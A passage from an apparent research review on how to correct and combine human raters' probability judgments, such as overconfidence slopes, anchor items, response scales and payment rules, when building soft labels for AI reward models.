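Sometimes the average should become less extreme. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* introduces a method that decides this case by case, and on several public datasets it made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. The paper also recommends extremizing away from the base rate (how often the event usually happens) rather than from 50%. Suppose a new model's answers beat an old model's in 70% of comparisons. If raters give the new model's answer a 60% chance in one comparison, extremizing should lower that number, because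 it is already below the 70% base rate.

I expect raters to need less extremizing than forecasters, because they all read the same two answers. One method that Satopää and colleagues tested in the tournaments treats part of any disagreement as a sign that people know different things, so it moves the average further from 50%. It was the most accurate method overall, but it did worse than a plain average of probits when nearly all the forecasters had worked in the same team. Extremizing may make no sense for matters of taste. If the developer wants to know what share of people would prefer a poem, and the answer is 70%, moving it to 93% makes it wrong.

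### Why the order of corrections matters

If the three raters who checked different claims all have a slope of 2, each writes 84% instead of 70%. That is too high for what one rater knows but too low for what all three know together, because their combined evidence justifies 93%. A developer who corrects only the individual overconfidence gets an average of 70%, which is further from 93% than the uncorrected 84%.

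If all raters share a slope and the developer averages log-odds, one multiplier can make both corrections. If their slopes differ, the developer has to correct each rater before averaging. Suppose two raters each have a calibrated confidence of 70%, but one favors A and has a slope of 2, while the other favors B and has a slope of 1. Their average should be 50%. But the first writes 84% for A and the second writes 30% for A, so the average log-odds are 0.42, or 60% for A. Multiplying 0.42 by any positive number still leaves A ahead.

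If the developer averages probabilities, the order of correcting and averaging matters even when raters share a slope. Suppose two raters with slopes of 2 have calibrated probabilities of 60% and 90%, which they write as 69% and 99%. Correcting each number and then averaging gives 75%, while averaging first and then correcting the mean gives 70%.

### Estimating each rater's errors

To correct raters individually, a developer needs to know how each one errs. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates this without knowing any correct answers. For each rater, it estimates how often they say A, B or "tie" when the right label is A, and likewise when it is B or a tie. The method guesses the right labels from everyone's ratings, uses those guesses to estimate each rater's error rates, and then uses the error rates to improve the guesses. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates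 barely change.

Suppose the algorithm has estimated that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the others choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds for A are 9 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The method therefore chooses A, with an estimated 80% probability that A is correct, although the majority chose B.

This method could help with raters who press "tie" to mean "I don't know". If a rater often does so on pairs where others agree on a winner, the method learns that that rater's ties carry little information about the answers. But the method can't detect a slope if the developer has reduced every rating to A, B or "tie".

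Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used the method to prepare data for DPO and two related training procedures. They removed every pair the algorithm classified as a tie and gave the remaining pairs more weight if their more reliable raters agreed. With the scaling coefficient set to 1, an evenly split pair gets a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous pair gets 0.88.

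For one small model, Llama-3-8B, they tested which parts of the method mattered, using the MultiPref dataset and DPO. These are the win rates on two automatic benchmarks, with the first adjusted for answer length:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| The same, without the pairs raters felt least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
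| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated error rates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Error rates and agreement weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Raters' stated confidence was therefore somewhat useful, but less useful than their pattern of agreement with other raters. The full method improved 32 of 36 scores across two datasets, two base models and three training procedures. Fifteen of those improvements were significant, and the other four scores fell slightly. The largest gains came with SimPO, a training procedure that performed very badly on one of the datasets without the correction.

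It's less clear that better knowledge of the raters produced these gains. The algorithm classed 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so it also removed many more contested pairs. The other dataset, from HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first rating of a pair as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. These six artificial raters used the scale differently, with some giving higher scores and others giving larger differences between answers, but each may combine many people.

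The method also measures correctness only by agreement among raters. If most raters misread a percentage in the same way, it will treat the misreading as correct and score the few who understood the percentage as less reliable.

### Rater-specific noise and scales

Another group of methods adds a number for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater k chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ_k · (r_A − r_B)))

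A rater with a θ of 1 follows the usual formula and, at a gap of 0.85, chooses A 70% of the time. At the same gap, a rater with a θ of 0.5 chooses A only 60% of the time. A rater with a θ of 0 chooses at random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* uses this to model how committed a rater is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, use it to rank AI models and to find raters whose choices conflict with the overall ranking. They suggest warning or excluding those raters.

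It is often impossible to estimate a θ for each voter from public votes. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for example, the Arena leaderboard data don't show who cast each vote.

When raters only choose between A and B, θ measures how reliably they follow the common ranking, but its meaning changes when they state probabilities. Qian and colleagues fit a similar model to soft labels, dividing the reward gap by a number σ for each judge. A rater with a slope of 2 gets a σ half as large as a rater with a slope of 1. The model therefore converts the first rater's 84% into a reward gap of 0.85, which is the correction a developer would want.

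But Qian and colleagues interpret a small σ as a sign of a discriminating and consistent judge, and their formula gives such judges more influence. Near 50%, the rater with a slope of 2 has about four times as much influence on the scores as an equally accurate rater with a slope of 1. The interpretation was reasonable for their judges, which were language models. The model outperformed simple averaging, and its estimates of σ correlated strongly with how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In Uppsala, however, the people who overstated their confidence were also less numerate and used the scale less regularly. For human raters, counting cycles would be a safer test of reliability, because it uses only their choices.

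A developer can also estimate separate cut-points for each rater on a verbal scale. This takes many labels per person, so statisticians often use hierarchical models, which pull the estimates for raters with few labels towards the group's average. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) adds annotator-specific parameters to a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model of judgments about mental healthcare. The aim is to smooth the labels while preserving important differences between annotators.

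### Strong preferences and inflated scales

All these models have to separate how strongly a rater feels from how the rater uses the scale, and they can't do this from ratings alone. If one rater writes 84%, 94% and 99% where others write 70%, 80% and 90%, that rater may have a slope of 2 or may feel twice as strongly.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in *am-ELO*. Doubling every score and halving every θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Reversing the sign of both also leaves them unchanged, but it reverses the ranking. They therefore require the θs to add up to 1, on the assumption that most raters work responsibly. This makes the solution unique, but any other nonzero total would fit the data equally well.

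*Who can we trust?* assumes that all judges share the same underlying scores, so its model attributes any difference in the strength of their preferences to how they use the scale, not to real differences in opinion. If a nurse has unusually strong and justified views about a dangerous drug dose, the model treats them as exaggeration. It also can't detect a slope that all judges share, because only the differences between judges affect the result.

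### Anchor items

Anchor items supply the missing information. Suppose a company asks raters to estimate what percentage of people would prefer A. It includes three pairs that a large panel has already judged, and one rater answers as follows:

| Actual share for A | Rater's estimate | Actual log-odds | Stated log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 85% | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| 90% | 99% | 2.20 | 4.60 |

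The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of

a = Σ(actual × stated) / Σ(actual²) = 12.3 / 6.2 ≈ 2.0

On an ordinary pair, the same rater writes 84%, which has log-odds of 1.66. Dividing by 2.0 gives 0.83, or 70%.

Three items are too few to rely on. If the rater had written 97% instead of 99% for the last item, the estimated slope would be 1.6 and the corrected answer 74%. The item with the most extreme share dominates the estimate, and a small change in percentage points also makes the largest difference in log-odds for that item.

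These anchors suit only a rater who forecasts other people's choices. If the labels record how sure the rater is of being right, the anchors should be questions of fact, and more of them are needed. To tell whether a rater's 84% answers are right 84% or 70% of the time, a developer would want more than 40 such answers, to bring the random error in the observed share down to about 7 points. The developer could combine answers given at different confidence levels by fitting one slope to them all. Since a person's slope can vary between tasks, the anchors should also resemble the rater's ordinary work.

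*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends this resemblance for a different reason. Its "golden questions" are test items that a company mixes into the ordinary work to check whether raters are making an effort, with a bonus for passing. The paper's theory implies that these questions should look like normal items and have very certain answers. Certainty makes careless raters easier to detect. If 99% of careful raters choose A on a pair, a rater who labels a fifth of the items at random chooses it only 89% of the time. If 60% of careful raters choose A, the careless rater chooses it 58% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 60%. In an experiment on Prolific, golden questions revealed raters' behavior better than traditional survey checks that instruct raters to give a particular answer.

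Questions with near-certain answers are poor anchors for estimating a rater's slope. If the right answer is 99%, a rater with a slope of 2 should write 99.99%, but raters probably round both numbers to 99 or 100. A developer who wants to correct scale use also needs items in the middle of the scale, where the right answer is hardest to know.

Matters of taste may have no anchors. *How Humans Help LLMs* argues that checking raters against experts works poorly for preferences, because people can legitimately disagree, and proposes monitoring each rater's consistency instead. This can catch careless raters, but it would miss someone who always writes 84% for a 70% preference, because that error is consistent.

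### Vote shares instead of stated probabilities

Instead of asking raters for percentages, which they may exaggerate, a developer can ask several people to choose between A and B and use the share who choose A as the soft label. But with few raters, this share is very imprecise. If 70% of the population prefers A, four randomly chosen raters will all choose it 24% of the time, producing a label of 100%. With ten raters this happens only 3% of the time, but the share is still typically off by about 14 points.

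Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, note that most language datasets have only three to five labels per item, which limits how much a model can learn about the crowd's views. They trained a model to detect hate speech on data with one to five labels per text. Using soft labels instead of majority labels made the model's confidence slightly more accurate but made little difference to its classifications. Even with soft labels, it was often highly confident about texts that people had disagreed about.

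Developers may not need many labels on each pair if they have enough pairs. *Judging with Confidence* tested two ways to spend a budget of 50,000 labels. It trained one version of a judge model on 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each, and another on 50,000 with one label each. The second version gave a probability p that the label was B and received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the label was B and 0 if it was A. If 70% of labels for similar pairs are B, the average reward is highest at p = 0.7, so the model can learn the share of B labels from pairs with one label each.

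The researchers compared the models' predictions with shares from ten new labels. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, the typical error was 31 points after training on ten labels per pair and 28 points after training on single labels. They conclude that many single labels are the better use of a budget. But the two versions also used different training methods, so the difference may not come from the labels. Rescaling the original model's log-odds by one fitted number, much as a developer would correct a rater's slope, reduced the typical error to 29 points.

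The study doesn't show how well this works with people who differ in numeracy, because all the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted with randomly chosen personas.

A vote share measures how much raters disagree, not how confident they are. If ten raters are each 55% sure that A is better, all ten may choose it, and the share is 100%. The share is the better measure of how contested a question is, but a developer still has to ask raters whether they could judge the answers at all.

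Majority voting doesn't remove errors in understanding, either. In the larger experiment by Hutmacher and colleagues, only 44% of British workers correctly read a table that favored climate regulations. If 101 such workers voted independently on what the table showed, the majority would be right about one time in nine, which is less often than a single worker.

### Weighting raters by numeracy

Research on forecasting gives some support to weighting people by numeracy. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues studied thousands of forecasters and found that the better ones scored higher on numeracy, political knowledge and intelligence. But forecasts can be checked against outcomes, so this research doesn't show that a less numerate person's preference for one answer over another is mistaken.

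Suppose 30% of raters are less numerate, and 80% of that group prefer answer A, which explains a medical risk in plain words. Of the other raters, 40% prefer A and 60% prefer answer B, which gives detailed statistics. Overall, A wins with 52%. Excluding the less numerate raters lowers A's share to 40%, and counting them at half weight lowers it to 47%. In both cases the reward model learns to score B higher even though most raters preferred A, and the result is worst for people who have trouble with statistics.

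Methods that estimate reliability from agreement can have the same effect even when no one tests numeracy. A rater who consistently holds a minority view will tend to get a low reliability score, although Huang and colleagues say that their "true" preference is only a statistical summary and doesn't imply a single correct answer. Majority voting has a similar problem, and Khurana and colleagues warn that it removes minority voices in areas such as hate speech. In the PluriHarms simulations, filtering raters by consistency changed some safety verdicts, but it is unclear whether the changes removed errors or opinions.

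Correcting a rater's slope avoids much of this problem. Dividing log-odds by 2 turns 84% into 70% and 16% into 30%, so the rater's choice stays the same. In the medical example, raters would still choose A 52% of the time.

The correction reduces how much a rater's soft label moves the average. This is fair if the rater was exaggerating, but if the preference really was stronger, the developer has removed part of what the rater wanted to express. Without good anchors, the developer can't tell which it was, and raters who have little experience with percentages may need more anchors.

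When a comparison depends on reading a number correctly, changing the scale doesn't help, because the choice itself may be wrong. It would make sense to weight raters by how well they judge that kind of comparison. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for how closely a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, this produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. A developer could apply the same idea to numeracy by giving raters who misread tables less weight on questions about what a table shows, but full weight when they compare two condolence letters. The medical example shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart, since a rater could prefer the plain explanation for sensible reasons or because they didn't understand the statistics.

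## Interfaces, instructions and training that reduce the distortion

These corrections all adjust numbers that raters have already given. A developer can also change how raters give their answers, so that fewer numbers need correcting. The most direct test of this idea is a Dutch survey about health risks.

### Typing a number or clicking on a line

*Disease Prevention > Main Measure (September 2008)* (Kooreman and Carman, 2009) documents a survey sent to 8,143 adults in a representative Dutch panel. The 5,818 who responded estimated their chances of dying within ten years, catching the flu next winter or developing various diseases. A third typed a number into a box, a third clicked on a line from 0% to 100%, and a third clicked on the same line with a magnifier that enlarged the part around the cursor. Each person got one of these methods at random and also took a numeracy test (Carman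 and Kooreman, 2010, *Flu Shots, Mammogram, and the Perception of Probabilities*).

Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that both visual scales reduced answers of 0%, 50% and 100% compared with the text box, especially among people with low numeracy. Answers from all three methods correlated with people's health behavior and outcomes, and where the methods differed, the visual scales seemed slightly better. People with high and low numeracy alike rated the survey highest when they used the plain line without the magnifier.

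A magnifier could still be useful for preference data. Going from 97% to 99% changes the log-odds by 1.1, as much as going from 50% to 75%. On a 400-pixel line from 0% to 100%, the first change is 8 pixels and the second is 100. A magnifier makes the smaller change easier to mark, though a rater may not be able to tell 97% from 99%.

The correlations with health outcomes don't show whether the percentages were right. If everyone had a log-odds slope of 2, the people at greatest risk would still give the highest numbers, and the correlations would change little. Carman and Kooreman found that people knew some of the factors that raise a risk but judged its size very poorly. Even so, people's own estimates predicted who would get a flu shot or a mammogram far better than epidemiological estimates did. The visual scales thus seem to reduce focal answers without losing information, but there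 is no evidence that they bring anyone's slope closer to 1. Like other explicit response options, they may also hide ignorance.

The survey made an exception when assigning methods to participants whose browsers could show only the text box. These participants may have been older or less used to computers. Unless the analysis excluded them, part of the difference in results between the text box and the line could come from who used each method.

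YouGov's *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses* also reports that text boxes encourage round numbers more than sliders do, but that large sliders are hard to take in on a small screen. Roster, Lucianetti and Albaum (2015) gave Italian business managers either sliders or ordinary buttons and found no significant difference in their answers. The benefit in the Dutch survey may therefore come from seeing the whole scale, and a row of buttons might work about as well as a line.

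The evidence is mixed on whether pictures help less numerate people the most. *Revisiting the Open Sampling format* (Tiede, Henninger and Kieslich, 2021) reports five studies in which 1,575 people chose between gambles. Some saw a table of prizes and probabilities, and others saw graphics, such as a grid of 100 raffle tickets with a prize on each. In the first study, people with the grid took 7 seconds per choice instead of 14, and they chose the gamble with the higher average payoff about equally often (77% and 78%). A version that grouped identical tickets together improved choices in all three studies that tested it. But the effect of the format didn't depend on numeracy in three of the four studies that measured it. These results may differ from those of the Dutch participants because people here were reading probabilities rather than stating them.

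### Frequencies, words, ranges and counters

A rater who is 70% sure that A is better could report this in several other ways:

| Format | What the rater does | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Answers "70" when asked how many of 100 equally sure judgments would be right | 0.70 |
| Words with numbers | Marks a point on a line that has both verbal labels and percentages | The position of the mark, such as 0.70 |
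| Range | Marks everything from 60% to 80% | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Counters | Puts seven of ten counters on A and three on B | 0.70 |
| Yes, no or unsure | Answers "yes" for A and "unsure" for B | Two words, which the developer converts into a probability |

Some psychologists expect frequencies to be easier to understand than percentages because people can picture cases more readily. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, tested both formats on people who use Scottish avalanche forecasts. Some gave the percentage chance that a person crossing a steep slope would trigger an avalanche at each of the five danger levels. Others estimated how many of 100 such slopes would avalanche, or on how many of 100 such days a slope would avalanche.

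For the lowest danger level, answers given as percentages differed significantly from answers given as either kind of frequency. The format accounted for about 6% of the variation in answers when people thought of slopes and 11% when they thought of days. At the next level, only the answers about days differed clearly from the percentages. People also gave different numbers for "possible", "likely" and "very likely" depending on the format. Asking for frequencies can therefore change the answer as well as make the question clearer, and a developer who switches formats partway through a project may mistake the shift for a change in raters' opinions.

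The frequency format did little to correct the main misunderstanding, which was that danger rises evenly from level to level. Avalanche services intend it to rise more and more steeply, but the average answers across all formats rose almost in a straight line, from 9 to 24, 46, 66 and 84 out of 100. Only 8% of people who gave percentages described a steepening rise, compared with 9% of those who thought of days and 14% of those who thought of slopes. Professional forecasters made similar errors, so experience with the scale wasn't enough to prevent them either.

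A developer who wants to ask about a rater's own confidence as a frequency, rather than about other people's choices, would need a question like "If you made 100 judgments feeling as sure as you do now, how many would be right?" That question is hard to follow for someone who has trouble with percentages.

The slider in the avalanche survey started at 0, so an untouched slider looked like an answer of 0%, and Ebert and colleagues discarded one answer for this reason. If a preference slider starts in the middle, every comparison that a hurried rater skips counts as a tie. A simple fix is to show no marker until the rater clicks.

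Adding words to the numbers seems to make people more comfortable without changing their answers much. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, had 86 Dutch family doctors judge probabilities in 15 descriptions of common medical situations, using a scale with words, one with numbers and one with both. In the 12 situations that asked for a single probability, neither the estimates nor the doctors' confidence in them differed significantly between the scales. The least experienced doctors tended to prefer words, the most experienced preferred numbers, and those in between preferred the combined scale.

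The researchers conclude that all three scales are equally suitable, but only about 29 doctors used each scale for any one situation, and their estimates varied widely. In one situation, the average was 57 with words and 76 with numbers. The study could easily have missed differences large enough to matter for a reward model, and it didn't test the doctors' numeracy. More encouraging practical evidence for the combined scale comes from an earlier project, in which cancer specialists who disliked other methods used it to estimate 150 to 175 probabilities an hour.

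If a developer uses verbal labels, it helps to label every point on the scale. *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys* describes experiments that changed the spacing between the points of a five-point scale, and the colors and numbers at its ends. These changes affected answers when only the end points had verbal labels, but not when every point had one.

A range records how unsure a rater is, which a single number can't. Suppose one rater marks 45–55% and another marks 20–80%. Both ranges are centered on 50%, but the first rater thinks the answers are about equally good, while the second can hardly judge. The first range implies a reward gap between −0.2 and 0.2, and the second a gap between −1.4 and 1.4. *Capturing Richer Information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2020) tested such answers in surveys and found that the ranges contained information about people's uncertainty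 that single answers miss. Because the rater gives the range directly, the developer doesn't have to infer it from a rounding habit. However, people tend to make their ranges too narrow, as the pandemic forecasts showed, and a less numerate rater has to choose two numbers instead of one.

A rater could show a whole distribution by dividing ten counters among the five steps from "A much better" to "B much better", instead of just between A and B. Four on "A much better", four on "A slightly better" and two on "tie" would show that the rater is sure of the direction but unsure of the size. This method needs no percentages and would suit a touchscreen, which *Touching beliefs* (2018) uses for survey questions about expectations. But ten counters can't express anything between 90% and 100%, where reward gaps change fastest. No known study has tried this method with people who rate AI answers.

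### Soft labels with and without percentages

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected soft labels without asking for probabilities. They had 480 Prolific workers look at images of digits and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. If a worker answered "yes" for 7, "unsure" for 1 and "no" for the rest, the researchers counted these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, then rescaled them to add up to 1, which gives 67% for 7 and 33% for 1. The final label was the average over about six workers.

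Collecting new labels can improve a classifier just by correcting old mistakes, so Pavlovic and colleagues compared their soft labels with hard labels based on the same workers' majority choices. On handwritten digits that workers disagreed about, the soft labels raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the classifier. The researchers consider it more important that soft labels improved calibration, particularly on difficult images, and made results more consistent across training runs.

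Calibration here meant how closely a classifier's probabilities matched the spread of the workers' answers, so a classifier that had learned a mistake most workers made would still have scored well.

The researchers chose the weight of 0.5 for "unsure" themselves, which could be a weakness of the method because the developer is supplying a number that the rater never gave. The choice made little difference here, since counting "unsure" as much as "yes" changed accuracy by at most two points, sometimes up and sometimes down.

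Pavlovic and colleagues avoided percentages partly because people are poorly calibrated when they estimate numbers. The research they cite supports this best for numerical ranges, where people are very overconfident. It found little general overconfidence on questions with two options, so their argument is weaker for preference data, where each comparison has two options, than for digits. Digits also have an intended answer, which many pairs of AI answers lack.

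Developers can distinguish a tie from uncertainty by asking separately whether A is better and whether B is better. Two answers of "no" mean that the rater considers them equally good, while two answers of "unsure" mean that the rater can't tell. A single slider would record 50% in both cases. Developers have to keep the original answers, though, because converting two answers of "unsure" into probabilities gives 50% each and loses the distinction.

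In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 Prolific workers directly for probabilities about what small, blurry photographs showed, such as frogs, trucks or airplanes. Workers typed a probability for the most likely of ten classes, could add one for the second most likely, and ticked any classes they thought were definitely wrong. If someone wrote 70% for truck and 20% for automobile, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the other classes that the worker hadn't ruled out.

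Collins and colleagues trained image classifiers on labels from about 6 people per photograph. These classifiers performed about as well as ones trained on an older dataset, in which 51 people per photograph each chose one class. Each new judgment took considerably longer, so paid time fell by much less than the number of people.

Such a comparison can easily make a method look better than it is, as the calibration results show. The classifiers' calibration error was 0.277 with hard labels, 0.201 with the older crowd's labels, and 0.203 with both the typed probabilities and uniform labels, which contain no information about the photograph. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from making the classifiers less confident in all their predictions. The typed probabilities did contain useful information, however, because they led to predictions that fit the crowd's answers better than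 uniform labels did, with a loss of 1.37 compared with 1.60.

Neither study measured numeracy. Collins and colleagues excluded workers who repeatedly typed numbers outside 0 to 100, left out a probability or declared their own choice impossible. These are sensible quality checks, but they may have removed some of the least numerate workers before training. Neither study gave both formats to comparable workers, so the results can't show whether "unsure" or a typed percentage makes a better label.

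### Paying for honest probabilities

Economists have designed payment rules under which people earn the most, on average, by stating what they believe. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, tested two of these rules on 470 American Mechanical Turk workers. One third received a flat 20 cents for each answer, and the others received a bonus that depended on their answers.

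Under the binarized scoring rule, a worker wins a fixed prize with a probability of

1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability that a statement is true, and y is 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't. *Judging with Confidence* used the same expression to train a judge model. Suppose a worker believes there is a 70% chance that the statement is true. Stating 70% gives a 79% chance of the prize, stating 84% gives 77%, and stating 50% gives 75%. The cost of a wrong number is the square of the error, so moderate exaggeration costs very little. With a prize of one dollar, writing 84% instead of 70% costs the worker two cents on average.

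The other rule, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, gives the worker either a bet on the statement or a lottery. The computer draws a random percentage. If it is higher than the probability the worker stated, the worker plays a lottery whose chance of winning is the percentage drawn. Otherwise, the worker wins if the statement is true. A worker who believes 70% but states 84% does worse if the computer draws 75%, because they get a bet they think has a 70% chance of winning instead of a lottery with a 75% chance.

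All workers used the same slider and were told that 50 meant "totally uncertain". They judged the chances of events such as die rolls, their own answers to four true-or-false questions, and other people's answers to the same questions. For the die rolls and similar events, average accuracy didn't differ between the three payment methods, but less educated workers were more accurate under the two complex rules. For the quiz, workers answered exactly 50% most often under the flat payment, less often under the lottery rule and least often under the scoring rule. Under the scoring rule, workers who moved away from 50% were more likely to move in the right direction, which suggests they had thought about the question.

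These gains came at a price. The flat payment took the least time, and workers found the lottery rule the hardest to understand.

Numeracy, education and attention were all associated with better estimates of the random events under every payment method. This result has limited relevance to raters because the numeracy test and the task both asked about dice and coins, so people who could do the arithmetic did well on both. But it does show that payment doesn't make up for a lack of understanding. If a rater believes that 84% is the right way to express a 70% belief, a rule that rewards honesty will reward the rater for writing 84%. Burdea and Woon similarly conclude that the quality of online answers may depend less on a rule's formal properties than on whether people understand the task and make an effort.

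Every such rule also needs an outcome to base the payment on, and matters of taste have none. Paying raters for agreeing with others would provide one, but it would also teach raters with unusual tastes to hide them.

### Instructions and calibration training

The simplest remedy is to explain the scale. The Uppsala participants had read such an explanation and were much better calibrated than the British sample, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the explanation. Burdea and Woon also asked five questions to check that each worker understood the scale, giving the correct answer after two errors. Everyone in their study went through this, so we can't tell how much it helped.

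Calibration training gives people feedback on how their confidence compares with their accuracy. A rater answers a set of factual questions, states a confidence in each answer, and then sees a summary such as "When you said 84%, you were right 70% of the time." The rater then answers another set, and the company checks whether confidence and accuracy are closer.

The rater with a compressed perception of numbers (k = 0.5) overstates beliefs of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% by 9, 14, 14 and 9 points. This rater could roughly correct these errors by subtracting about 12 points from each report. But at 50%, where no correction is needed, the same rule gives 38%, which turns a tie into a preference for the other answer. The feedback should therefore cover several confidence levels, including guesses.

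A company also has to measure the slope again after training its raters. If a rater has learned to write 70% when they believe 70%, dividing the log-odds by the old slope of 2 would change this correct label to about 60%.

People may also improve without feedback. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes* (1993) reports that people gave consistent probabilities with each of three methods, and that their stated probabilities fell slightly but significantly during the experiment as they became less overconfident. If a study only compares raters before and after training, this drift could look like an effect of the training, so the study needs a comparison group that practices without feedback.

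Teaching numeracy has had effects that lasted longer than one session. Silverstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which improving college students' numeracy protected their financial literacy and healthy behaviors over a semester, and mention other work in which it made perceptions of risk more consistent. These are encouraging signs of transfer, because the benefits extended beyond the exercises the students had practiced. However, these outcomes are very different from a confidence rating on two AI answers.

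No known study has given preference raters calibration feedback and followed them afterwards. The main doubt is whether the training would transfer, since a rater's slope can differ between a trivia quiz and a comparison of essays. A visual scale has the advantage of appearing with every comparison, so raters don't have to remember what they were taught. But the Dutch survey, the avalanche survey and the payment experiment each tested people on only one occasion, and raters may use a scale differently after a thousand comparisons.

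### An experiment from the screen to the reward model

Each of these studies covers one part of the path from a rater's belief to a trained model. Extending the response-format study proposed for PluriHarms to reward model training could cover the whole path in one experiment.

Researchers would first test the numeracy of a large pool of online workers, using a number-line task and questions that are not widely available online, such as those by Silverstein and colleagues. They would also measure general reasoning and reading. A week later, they would randomly assign the workers to one of three screens: a text box for a percentage, a 0–100% line with no starting marker, or a scale with a verbal label on each step. On all three, raters would report how sure they are that the chosen answer is better.

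The number of raters needed depends on the size of the effect. In Uppsala, the standardized link between numeracy and overconfidence was about 0.21. The study would need about 350 raters per screen, or 1,050 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a screen removes a link of this size entirely. If the screen only halved the link, the study would need about 1,350 per screen. The smaller study is a reasonable start.

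Each rater would make 160 judgments:

- 80 ordinary comparisons of AI answers
- 60 anchor items, in which a checkable fact decides which answer is better
- 20 of the ordinary comparisons again, at the end

The anchors should range from easy to nearly impossible, so that good raters have reason to use the whole scale. Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013) set a useful precedent in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* by comparing five response formats on events whose objective probabilities were available. The anchors would also be used to convert the verbal scale to numbers. If raters are right 73% of the time on the anchors when they tick "probably A", that answer becomes a label of 0.73.

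With 350 raters, each screen yields 28,000 ordinary labels. That is enough to label the same 7,000 pairs on every screen, with two labels per pair from the more numerate half of the raters and two from the less numerate half. At two minutes per judgment and $15 an hour, the labels for all the screens would cost about $84,000.

The researchers would then train separate reward models, starting from the same base model, on the labels from each combination of half and screen. They would do this once with hard labels, once with soft labels as stated, and once with soft labels corrected using the anchors. For the verbal scale, the "stated" labels would use probabilities fixed in advance, as developers do now. Training five models with different random seeds on each of the 18 resulting training sets would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

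To test the models, researchers would have 50 new people choose between A and B on each of 500 further pairs. These people's numeracy should vary as widely as the public's, because a panel of statisticians might favor answers full of statistics. The researchers would measure how often each model ranks the two answers as the majority does, and how closely its probabilities match the share who chose A. Before making the second measurement, they should rescale each model's reward gaps by one number, fitted on separate pairs. Otherwise a change of scale alone could look like an improvement.

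The hard labels serve as a control. If numeracy only changes how people use the scale, models trained on hard labels from the two halves of the raters should be about equally good and rank answers alike. Models trained on stated probabilities should differ most with the text box and less with the line or the words, and the anchor correction should reduce the difference. If the models already differ with hard labels, the two halves prefer different answers or understand them differently, and a better scale won't remove that difference.

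The same data could also test the case in which unequal slopes reverse a ranking. Because both halves label every pair, the researchers could build one training set in which the less numerate raters label all the medical questions and the more numerate raters label the rest, and a second set with the roles reversed. If reward models trained on the two sets rank answers the same way even though the raters' slopes clearly differ, a company would have little reason to redesign its screens to improve the reward model.
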